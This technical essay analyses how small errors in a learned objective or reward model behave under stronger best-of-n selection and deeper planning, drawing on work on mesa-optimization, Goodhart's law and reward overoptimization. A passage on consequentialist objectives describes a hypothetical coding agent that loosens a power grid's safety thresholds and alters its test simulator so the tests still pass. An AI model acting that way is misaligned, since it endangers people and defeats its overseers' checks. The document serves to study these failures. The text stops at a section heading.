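# How small errors in a learned goal behave under stronger search and optimization

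## Approximate alignment and the claim that harder search makes it worse

Some machine-learning systems choose their actions by searching. They score possible actions or plans by some criterion and take the one with the highest score. If a system learned its criterion in training, the criterion may be a slightly inaccurate copy of the goal the designers trained for, a condition called approximate alignment. A common worry in AI safety is that this inaccuracy matters little when the search is weak but a great deal when it is strong.

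The term "approximate alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its outward behavior. A chess program that tries out moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without running a search.

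Ordinary training is already a search, since it adjusts a network's weights until the network scores well. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if the network it finds is an optimizer too. There are then two objectives. The training objective (their "base objective") is the function that training uses to select a network. The learned objective (their "mesa-objective") is the criterion that the network itself uses to choose between options. In symbols, with θ for the weights and π for the resulting behavior:

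$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Training evaluates only the behavior π and never compares the learned objective with the training objective, so a wrong learned objective survives as long as it yields good behavior on the training data. Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a great deal of selection goes into finding options that satisfy a search's criterion, so people should want what the criterion selects for.

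### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment

A system is pseudo-aligned if its learned objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but would disagree with it on some of the data the system might meet later. Hubinger and colleagues list three ways this can happen.

In proxy alignment, the learned objective differs from the training objective but correlates with it during training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose learned objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a house with potted plants, it may vacuum up the soil.

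In suboptimality alignment, the learned objective is wrong, and the system behaves well only because its reasoning is limited or mistaken. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned the objective of minimizing the total amount of stuff in existence, and falsely believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean diligently until it learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt.

In approximate alignment, the learned objective and the training objective are "approximately the same function up to some degree of approximation error". The error exists because the system has to represent the objective internally, and it can occur even if the system isn't pursuing a different kind of goal or acting on a mistaken belief. If a network cannot represent the training objective perfectly, even the best-aligned version of that network will contain some error and so cannot be perfectly robustly aligned. Hubinger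 and colleagues add that a network with more capacity is less likely to have this problem, but more likely to become an optimizer in the first place.

The definition of approximate alignment does not specify how large the error is, which options it favors, or whether it grows when the system searches more. "Risks from Learned Optimization" warns elsewhere that optimizers may take extreme actions and that a pseudo-aligned system's two objectives may differ greatly on unfamiliar data, but those warnings cover learned optimizers in general. The paper links a change in behavior to longer running only in its discussion of suboptimality alignment, where a system may at first know only a simple, harmless strategy and later find a complicated, harmful one. Good behavior that breaks down under more search therefore does not prove approximate alignment, and distinguishing the kinds of pseudo-alignment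 takes further tests.

### From a small error to a large one

The claim that approximation errors grow under harder search is a further inference. A search returns the option that scores highest on the learned objective, and that score is the option's value on the training objective plus an error. Unless the error is the same for every option, some options are overrated, which makes them more likely to be selected. The selected option therefore tends to be overrated even when the scores are right on average, and a search that compares more options has more chances to find a large overestimate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

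Unfamiliar options add to the problem. Strong optimization moves a system toward outputs that were rare in the training data of the scorer (any learned function that ranks options), as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. The scorer may then rely on superficial signs of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

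Even if some error must remain in a learned goal, it doesn't follow that the error becomes dangerous under stronger search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a scorer that adds the same constant to every option. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so searching harder does no harm. For the error to become a problem, it has to vary between options, and the search has to be able to reach some of the overrated ones. Real damage also requires that those options be bad.

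Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give one of the most explicit recent arguments that harder search makes approximate alignment worse. They split a trained model's shortfall into three parts: the model class is too limited (approximation error), the data are finite (estimation error), and training stops before finding the best weights (optimization error). In practice all three are above zero, so a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective exactly. They then cite mathematical results in which strong optimization of a flawed measure can reduce what the measure was meant to track, and call this outcome a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

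The first half of that argument is sound, but the second is weaker because a positive average shortfall does not show whether the options favored by a search are overrated. The mathematical results depend on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, and Maier and colleagues themselves think nobody can establish this beforehand for such systems. That uncertainty is a decent reason for caution but a poor basis for a prediction. Their "strong optimization" also means concentrating on high-scoring models in the space of possible weights, whereas the question about approximate alignment concerns a finished model that searches over actions.

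### Three outcomes that people run together

An option's proxy score is the score the scorer gives it, and its true score is the score the intended objective would give it. The gap is the proxy score minus the true score for the chosen option. Claims that errors "get worse" under search can mean that the gap widens, that the true score stops rising, or that the true score falls.

Suppose there are 1,000 options. The true scores of 999 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer gets every one of these right. The remaining option is worthless, with a true score of 0, but the scorer gives it a 5. Averaged over all the options, the error is only 0.005. Now draw n options at random, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This procedure is known as best-of-n. The expected results are:

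| Candidates drawn (n) | Proxy score | True score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | under 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 31 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 1.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.53 | 0.37 | 3.16 |

The gap widens from the first row to the last. The true score rises until about 31 candidates, levels off, and then falls below its starting value. An experimenter who stopped at ten candidates would correctly report a growing gap and an improving system. If the overrated option had a true score of 1 instead of 0, the gap would still widen, but the true score would never fall.

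All three outcomes occur outside made-up cases. Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gap between the scores widens but the true score keeps rising. With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true score. Wahi reports a flat true score in a production system, where changing a prompt to use a judge model's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports a falling true score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. In best-of-n runs with up to 48 candidates, the reward model's score kept rising while accuracy declined. Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy score still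 rises but the true score falls.

Theorists have their own labels, based on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the proxy becomes less and less informative about the goal among the very highest-scoring options, yet the goal still rises to its maximum. It reserves "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so a true score that drops somewhat from its peak and then levels off counts as "weak", though most practitioners would call that harmful. Khalaf and colleagues show that the true score can also decline from the start,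 or decline first and recover later.

The gap between the proxy score and the true score is meaningful only if both use the same scale. Wahi points out that changing the units or offset of either score changes the gap, and recommends reporting both scores separately. If a study reports only the gap, or only the proxy score, readers cannot tell a harmless outcome from a harmful one.

### Measuring how hard a system searches

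Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for a high proxy score. For best-of-n, the obvious measure is n. For a game-playing program, it might be the number of moves the program looks ahead or the number of continuations it simulates before each move. When the trained weights stay fixed and only the amount of search per decision changes, that amount is called the search budget.

Some measures try to cover many methods at once. Hubinger and colleagues count optimization power in bits, meaning the number of times a search cuts the space of possibilities in half. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates comes to about ten bits. A more common choice is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case how far the selected outputs have moved from what the system would produce without selection. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues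 use the formula

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. Sixty times the sampling buys only four more units of distance.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization strength within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the weights step by step to raise the proxy score, moved much further in KL than best-of-n did, both when improving the true score and when ruining it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the true score against the proxy score. This is because a system can move far in directions that affect neither score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a lot. Wahi makes the related point that distance alone does not determine the harm, because a serious scoring error may lie right next to the starting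 point, while a long move may pass only through regions where the scorer is accurate. Varying one method from weak to strong therefore gives much better evidence about the effects of stronger optimization than comparing two methods at the same nominal distance.

### Learned scorers as stand-ins for learned objectives

A direct test of the claim that harder search makes approximate alignment worse would take a network that does its own searching, identify its learned objective, and increase the amount of search. Few networks would allow such a test. The clearest candidate plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that this network stores planned routes in particular internal channels and extends them from both ends, though nobody had programmed it to plan. When they erased the stored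 contents of those channels, its success rate dropped by 57.6%. They call the network a model organism of learned optimization, and say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

Evidence from language models is more fragmentary. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found internal features that represent an upcoming word, such as "accountant", and cause the model to write "an" before it. On rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. Other work has found something like an internal estimate of success. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, identified a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the current approach is to work. Pushing the model toward low values made it backtrack and explore. *Sparse Reward Subsystem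 in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that encode the expected value of the current state. These estimates are closely related to a learned objective, but a model could use one to detect that its current approach is failing without using it to compare plans.

Most experiments therefore combine a human-written search with a learned scorer. This setup preserves much of the problem, because the scorer's limited capacity and finite training data give it roughly the kind of errors a learned goal would have, and the winner's curse works the same way whether the search is written or learned. Experimenters can also read every score and change the search budget at will, which they cannot easily do when the search runs inside a network.

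A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for a learned objective because its errors arise differently. It learns to predict ratings, so training corrects a bad prediction even if that prediction would have led to good behavior. Hubinger and colleagues note this as an advantage of hand-written search. Training corrects a learned objective only through the behavior it produces, so errors that never changed a choice during training can persist. The reward model also plays a different role. When reinforcement learning trains a language model against it, the reward model is the training objective, so its flaws are in what the designers specified and not in the language model's copy of it. The "true" score is often a stand-in as well. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

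A separately trained scorer also does not develop jointly with the search that uses it, as the two did in the Sokoban network. That network's training objective penalized each step by 0.1, but the values encoded in its planning channels ignore route length. Taufeeque and colleagues call the discrepancy benign because the network extends its plans a few squares at a time, so the shorter route usually connects first. Using this knowledge, they made the network take the longer of two routes, exposing an error that the search process had been masking.

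## What theory says about picking the best of many candidates

A search can turn a small scoring error into a large loss when the scorer is nearly right on average but badly wrong about a few options. A harder search can then multiply the error many times over. If the scorer is nearly right about every option, no amount of search can do much harm. Best-of-n shows this difference most plainly because it only draws candidates and compares their scores.

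### Worst-case error and average error

Suppose the proxy score p of every option lies within e of its true score t. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true score. Then

$$t(a) \ge p(a) - e \ge p(b) - e \ge t(b) - 2e$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that a has a higher proxy score than b. So the chosen option is at most 2e worse than the best one. The argument doesn't depend on the number of options or how the search found the winner, so the 2e limit holds whether the search compares ten options or all of them.

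A small average error gives much weaker protection. Let π(y) be the probability that a single draw produces option y. Best-of-n can pick y only if y turns up at least once in n draws, and the chance of that is at most nπ(y). Writing P(y) for the probability that best-of-n picks y,

$$\sum_y P(y)\,|p(y)-t(y)| \;\le\; n \sum_y \pi(y)\,|p(y)-t(y)|$$

When the best of n candidates is chosen, the expected error of the chosen option is at most n times the average error of a random draw. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) relies on the same bound.

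The expected error can grow almost in proportion to n, as the bound allows. In the earlier example of 1,000 options, one of them overrated by 5, the average error was 0.005. The bound on the expected error is 0.05 at ten candidates and 1.0 at 200, and the actual values were 0.05 and 0.91. The bound becomes loose only when the search finds the bad option most of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the scorer's error by its mean square and ask how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. Their bound on this shortfall, called regret, has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because more draws give more chances of finding a good answer. The other grows in proportion to

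$$\sqrt{n \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

For each n, they also construct a case where the regret is provably about that large, up to logarithmic factors. A low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret once the search is strong enough.

The best compromise between the two parts improves slowly as the scorer gets more accurate. Ignoring logarithms, a tenfold cut in the scorer's typical error lets n rise about 4.6-fold and lowers the guaranteed regret by the same factor. Huang and colleagues show that a more cautious selection rule can get the full tenfold improvement, and that its guarantee doesn't worsen as the number of candidates grows. Sriraman and Block have a similar but simpler rule, a form of quantilizer, which draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top N/M. The factor multiplying the error then stays near M however large N becomes. Extra computation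 is therefore harmless in itself. It causes trouble in best-of-n because every extra candidate also makes the selection stricter.

Sriraman and Block are more favorable to best-of-n than Huang and colleagues are, mainly because they define success differently. They measure how often the chosen answer beats a random draw, and they measure the scorer's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By that standard, a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, although too large an n still hurts. The harmful cases that Huang and colleagues construct involve rare answers with extreme true scores, which barely affect the win rate. Win rate is a reasonable way to compare chatbot replies but a poor measure of safety, because a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one both count as one loss.

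### Normally distributed errors

The bounds say how bad things can get. For a typical case, suppose true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.3. The variance of the proxy score is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, and the expected true score of an option with proxy score p is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid p] = \frac{p}{1.09} \approx 0.92\,p$$

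With ten candidates, the winner's expected proxy score is about 1.61, the sum of a true score of 1.47 and a gap of 0.13 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). With 1,000 candidates, the true score is 3.10 and the gap is 0.28, so both have more than doubled. Selecting with a perfect scorer would give true scores of 1.54 and 3.24, so the error reduces the achievable gain by about 4% in both cases.

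*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that under normally distributed errors, the gap for best-of-n grows without bound as n rises. The true score also grows without bound, in constant proportion to the gap, even with a very inaccurate scorer. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 3, three times that of the true scores, the gap at 1,000 candidates is 9.2, but the expected true score is 1.03, compared with 0 for a random pick.

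The errors don't have to be independent of the true scores for this to hold. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the case where the two are jointly normal, with variance A for the true score, variance B for the error and covariance C between them. Under strong selection, the true score makes up this share of the proxy score:

$$\frac{A + C}{A + B + 2C}$$

If the error's variance is smaller than the true score's, the share is always positive. With the numbers above, it lies between 0.77 and 1.43, depending on the covariance. A share above 1 means the scorer underrates the best options. So when the error is small and jointly normal with the true score, harder search does not eventually do harm.

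### The same average error in a different shape

Now keep the true scores as they were and change the scorer. It is exactly right about 999 options in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by about 9.5, whatever that option's true score. The root-mean-square error is still 0.3, and the correlation between proxy and true scores is still 0.96. A researcher who compared the two scorers by either statistic would find them equally good. Their behavior under best-of-n is very different:

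| Candidates (n) | True score, normal errors | Gap, normal errors | True score, rare large errors | Gap, rare large errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.13 | 1.52 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.22 | 2.27 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 0.28 | 1.37 | 6.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.69 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 9.49 |

With ten candidates, the scorer with rare large errors does slightly better than the other scorer. By 1,000, it has lost more than half of the possible gain. It recovers slightly at 10,000 because each search then finds about ten overrated options and picks the one among them with the best true score.

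### Heavy tails

The errors of the rare-error scorer are a crude version of a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. A proxy score is also a sum, of a true score and an error. If the two are independent and only the error has a heavy tail, an extremely high proxy score most likely belongs to an ordinary option with an enormous error.

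In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a theorem about keeping only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true score, that the true score has a finite mean, and that the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. They also assume that, for large x, the true score is less likely to exceed x than the error is, by more than a factor of x. As the threshold rises, the expected true score then returns to the average of an unselected option, so the search ends up no better or worse than not searching. They also prove that the expected true score instead rises without limit if the error is independent, its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and true scores have no upper limit.

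El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens before the limit. When true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, the true score of the selected option first rises as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply back to where it started. If true scores also follow a power law, the proxy remains excellent when their tail is thicker than that of the errors, but eventually becomes harmful when the errors have the thicker tail. The harm may appear only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, the errors had a much thicker tail but were typically 256 times smaller than the variation in true scores, and the harm began only when selection reached about one option in four million.

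They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. If it is 0.99, the same may be true of selecting more strictly than the top 14%. The rule makes little sense for normally distributed errors, where stricter selection always helps. Judging whether strict selection will help therefore requires knowing something about the tails of the error as well as the correlation.

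Maier and colleagues arrange these results on a scale. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail thickens, the weak form of Goodhart's law appears, followed by the strong form, in which proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the selected options. They acknowledge that their proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and the order does not always hold. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true scores, and a lighter error tail makes the true score fall faster.

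Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unreliable measure of optimization pressure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a policy's rewards have a heavy tail, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. This second policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. Under a heavy tail, the first policy already produces such outputs often enough that making them somewhat more common adds little divergence. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard when training language models on human feedback, therefore can't rule out such a policy. The theorem doesn't show that training would find one, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under a plain KL penalty.

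To test whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A second, smaller reward model also looked light-tailed. These are distributions of proxy scores, not errors, but a heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

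### Errors that depend on the true score

If reward models have light tails, as the measurements suggest, their errors should be harmless as long as they are independent of the true scores. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, though they allow that the reward models in the two studies may have differed.

Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much the independence assumption matters. True scores follow a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exactly right about every option with a true score below −1 or above 1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the mediocre options in between. Every error has a light tail, and the errors average out to zero at each true score. Yet options with a proxy score above 1 (the top 37%) have an average true score of 0.74, while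 those above 4 (the top 2%) average only 0.32. Excellent options are scored without error, so they get a proxy score above 4 only if their true score is that high. Mediocre options get there much more often, through large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true score approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. The limit is actually 1, because mediocre options near the top of their range need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy score, but their point stands, since the average would have risen without limit if the errors had been independent of the true score.

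El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The errors again average zero at every true score, and their variance is also constant, but their tails are thicker for worse options. As selection tightens, the expected true score falls toward minus infinity. This requires options with arbitrarily low true scores, which few real problems have. Still, the case shows that knowing the mean and variance of the error, even separately for good and bad options, is not enough to rule out serious harm.

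### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures behind Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy differs from the goal, and selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly may leave the goal unchanged. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy.

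*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, treats the regressional type as the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. For the scorer with normal errors in the table, the correction multiplies every proxy score by 0.92. This removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. The correction would help a great deal with rare large errors, because anyone who knew about the errors of 9.5 would reject an option with a proxy score of 9 as too good to be true. But it requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and a system that simply maximizes its learned objective doesn't correct for them. The paper treats the extremal type as more worrying, because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning.

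Best-of-n normally involves only the regressional and extremal types. It chooses among candidates from a fixed source, and there is no adversary unless someone has trained that source to raise the proxy score. A system that acts in the world can fail in more ways because it may be able to change whatever produces its score.

### Unlimited optimization of a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes an agent that knows its environment completely and maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger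 them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Their theorem compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without knowing anything about its environment or its designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal is far more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world into a state nobody wants. A catastrophe, by their definition, is an expected outcome below some threshold V between these two levels. Avoiding one requires a proxy that carries at least this much information about the true objective:

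$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\, D(V \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is roughly the value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and ε. The quantity q is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried. Loosely, D measures the information needed to point to one safe outcome. Any given outcome is probably unattainable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/q safe outcomes.

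Marklund and colleagues argue that for their coding agent this could come to millions or billions of terabytes. That conclusion depends heavily on ε. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and q = one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. To reach terabytes for a single safe outcome, ε has to be so small that writing it out would take trillions of zeros after the decimal point. The main question is whether acceptable outcomes are really that rare, and the theorem doesn't answer it because ε is an input.

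The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. An extended version lets the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not at all between clusters. Real learned objectives generalize much more flexibly. The theorem also concerns objectives that carry too little information, rather than objectives with small errors. An approximately aligned system may have absorbed a great deal of information and still be slightly wrong.

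A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers weaker optimization. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy optimized at some positive level of pressure does better than acting in ignorance, provided the uninformed policies are not all equally good in reality. The result doesn't give that level. Marklund and colleagues also caution that developers usually stop training early and deploy systems with frozen weights, and that these systems don't explicitly maximize a consequentialist objective. They leave open when a frozen system is safe.

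### Which assumptions a learned objective might meet

The worst-case bound is the most reassuring result but the hardest to apply, because it requires the error to stay below e for every option a system might consider. Training measures error only on samples, which can't show that this is true. The bound could hold where there are few enough options to check one by one. Otherwise, the only certain limit may be the width of the scale, and it is no help to know that scores between 0 and 1 are off by at most 1.

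A small average error is much more plausible, since that is roughly what training aims for. But the factor-of-n bound requires the average to be over the same distribution that the candidates come from, so it isn't guaranteed for a system that learned its objective in one setting and searches in another. The bound also covers only sampling. A planner or a search guided by gradients can reach options that sampling would practically never produce. When Kwa and colleagues used an optimization method to look for token sequences that Starling would score highly, the best one was so improbable that the Llama model would have needed around 10^582 attempts to write it. It scored only 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the model's ordinary output, so this search found no enormous error even in a sequence that improbable.

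Independence is the assumption a learned objective is least likely to satisfy. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and approximate alignment gives a reason to expect this. A network that lacks the capacity to represent the whole training objective has to leave part of it out, and it will misjudge all the options that depend on that part in similar ways. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for correlated errors is encouraging, but it requires a jointly normal relationship that holds even at the extremes, where training provides the least data.

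The important measure is therefore the true score of the options the scorer ranks highest, at the strength of search the system will use. Ordinary accuracy tests give little information about this. A test on 100 random options would miss the flaw in the rare-error scorer nine times out of ten.

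## What theory says about planning further ahead

Best-of-n scores each finished candidate as a whole. A planner builds each candidate from a sequence of actions, then scores it by adding the rewards it predicts for those actions to a learned estimate of the rewards that follow. Both the predicted rewards and the estimate can be wrong. Looking further ahead gives errors in the predicted rewards more influence on the score and errors in the estimate less.

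### Reward errors and leaf-value errors

A lookahead search considers sequences of h actions. For each sequence it predicts the rewards R and then adds a leaf value V, a learned estimate of all the reward that would come afterward. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for g^t times its face value. With g = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. The score of a plan is

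$$R_0 + gR_1 + \dots + g^{h-1}R_{h-1} + g^h V$$

The planner takes the first action of the best-scoring plan, sees what happens, and plans again.

Suppose the planner correctly predicts where its actions lead, but each reward is wrong by at most r and the leaf value by at most v. The first reward can throw the score off by r, the second by gr, and so on, while the leaf value can throw it off by g^h v. The total error is at most

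$$r\,(1 + g + \dots + g^{h-1}) + g^h v \;=\; r\,\frac{1-g^h}{1-g} + g^h v$$

With g = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the bound behaves very differently for poor leaf values (v = 0.5) and good ones (v = 0.02):

| Steps searched (h) | Error bound, v = 0.5 | Error bound, v = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both columns approach r/(1 − g), which is 0.1 here and is the most that the reward errors can add up to over an endless future. Searching deeper lowers the bound when the error in the leaf values is larger than this, and raises it when the error is smaller.

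Deeper search shrinks errors in value estimates but accumulates errors in the reward itself. Only the second effect matches the prediction that harder search makes approximate alignment worse. In a chess program, the rules define winning exactly, so the reward has no error and all the flaws are in the value estimates at the leaves of the search tree. Such a program should usually benefit from looking further ahead, but that is weak evidence about what would happen to a system with a flawed goal.

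*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) proves a version of this bound for a planner that searches over subgoals. The loss from one decision is at most twice the error in the scores, plus a term for running too few simulations, which shrinks as the search tries each option more often. The factor of two appears for the same reason that best-of-n loses at most 2e.

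### A flaw that only deep search acts on

A small example shows how accumulated reward errors can change a decision. A planner with g = 0.9 must choose between a single payment of 1 now and a stream of 0.095 per step forever. The stream is worth 0.095/(1 − 0.9) = 0.95, so the single payment is better. The planner's reward function slightly overrates the stream, at 0.105 per step, but its leaf values are exactly right. Looking h steps ahead, it scores the stream at

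$$0.95 + 0.1\,(1 - 0.9^h)$$

This value is 0.997 at six steps and 1.002 at seven, so the planner chooses correctly when it looks up to six steps ahead. Looking any further makes it choose wrongly, which lowers its true score from 1 to 0.95.

The example depends on leaf values that are more accurate than the reward. That could happen if the designers trained the leaf values on real outcomes but the planner used a rougher reward function for the steps before them. If the leaf values had come from the flawed reward, they would already put the stream at 1.05, and the planner would choose wrongly even when looking one step ahead. In general, if leaf values exactly match a flawed reward and the planner predicts consequences correctly, searching deeper doesn't change its choices, apart from ties.

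If an experiment shows that performance stays flat as a planner looks further ahead, the planner's goal may still be wrong, because its leaf values may already include the error from training.

### Losses over a whole run

The score bound covers a single decision, but a planner decides at every step, so its losses can add up. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in learned values could make performance arbitrarily bad. Dimitri Bertsekas had already shown that they can't when the planner looks one step ahead, and Singh and Yee tightened his result.

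Let L be the planner's total loss from the starting state where it does worst. In that state it may pass over the best action because another one looks at least as good. If the rewards are exact, each action's score is off by at most gv, so the wrong choice costs at most 2gv. Everything the planner loses afterward comes to at most L, discounted once. Hence

$$L \le 2gv + gL, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \le \frac{2gv}{1-g}$$

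If each reward can also be wrong by up to r, the bound becomes (2gv + 2r)/(1 − g). The planner therefore does no worse than one that loses about twice its approximation error at every step. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward doesn't always mean the planner came close to succeeding at the task. If the only reward comes from reaching a distant goal and the discounting is steep, a planner that never reaches the goal may lose very little discounted reward.

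The bound can also be very loose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies it to a small problem about when to replace an engine, with g = 0.9. The value estimates are poor because they describe a policy that acts at random. The bound allows a loss of 72, but the actual loss is 2.3, and even the optimal policy earns only about 4 to 5.

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, show that looking h steps ahead is equivalent to looking one step ahead with leaf values that h − 1 steps of search have already improved. Substituting those improved values into Singh and Yee's formula gives a bound for deeper planners:

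$$L \le \frac{2}{1-g}\left[\,r\,\frac{1-g^h}{1-g} + g^h v\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is the earlier score bound, and the factor in front of it is 20 when g = 0.9. The bound on total loss falls from 9.2 at one step to 2.0 at fifty for the planner with poor leaf values, but rises from 0.56 to 2.0 for the planner with good leaf values.

That rise overstates the danger. A planner that looks ahead without limit maximizes its flawed reward, which misjudges the total value of any course of action by at most r/(1 − g) = 0.1. The planner therefore loses at most twice that, or 0.2, compared with a bound of 0.56 for a planner that looks one step ahead, even with good leaf values. The short-sighted planner can repeat the same small mistake at every step, whereas the one that looks all the way ahead follows a single consistent plan.

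If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − g). Unlimited planning loses at most 2r/(1 − g), which is a fraction 2r of that total. With r = 0.01, this is 2%, whatever the discount factor. Small reward errors can therefore make deeper planning somewhat worse, as in the stream example, but not disastrous if the errors are small everywhere. As with best-of-n, that is hard to guarantee, especially for the more distant situations that a deeper search considers.

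### When search also trains the leaf values

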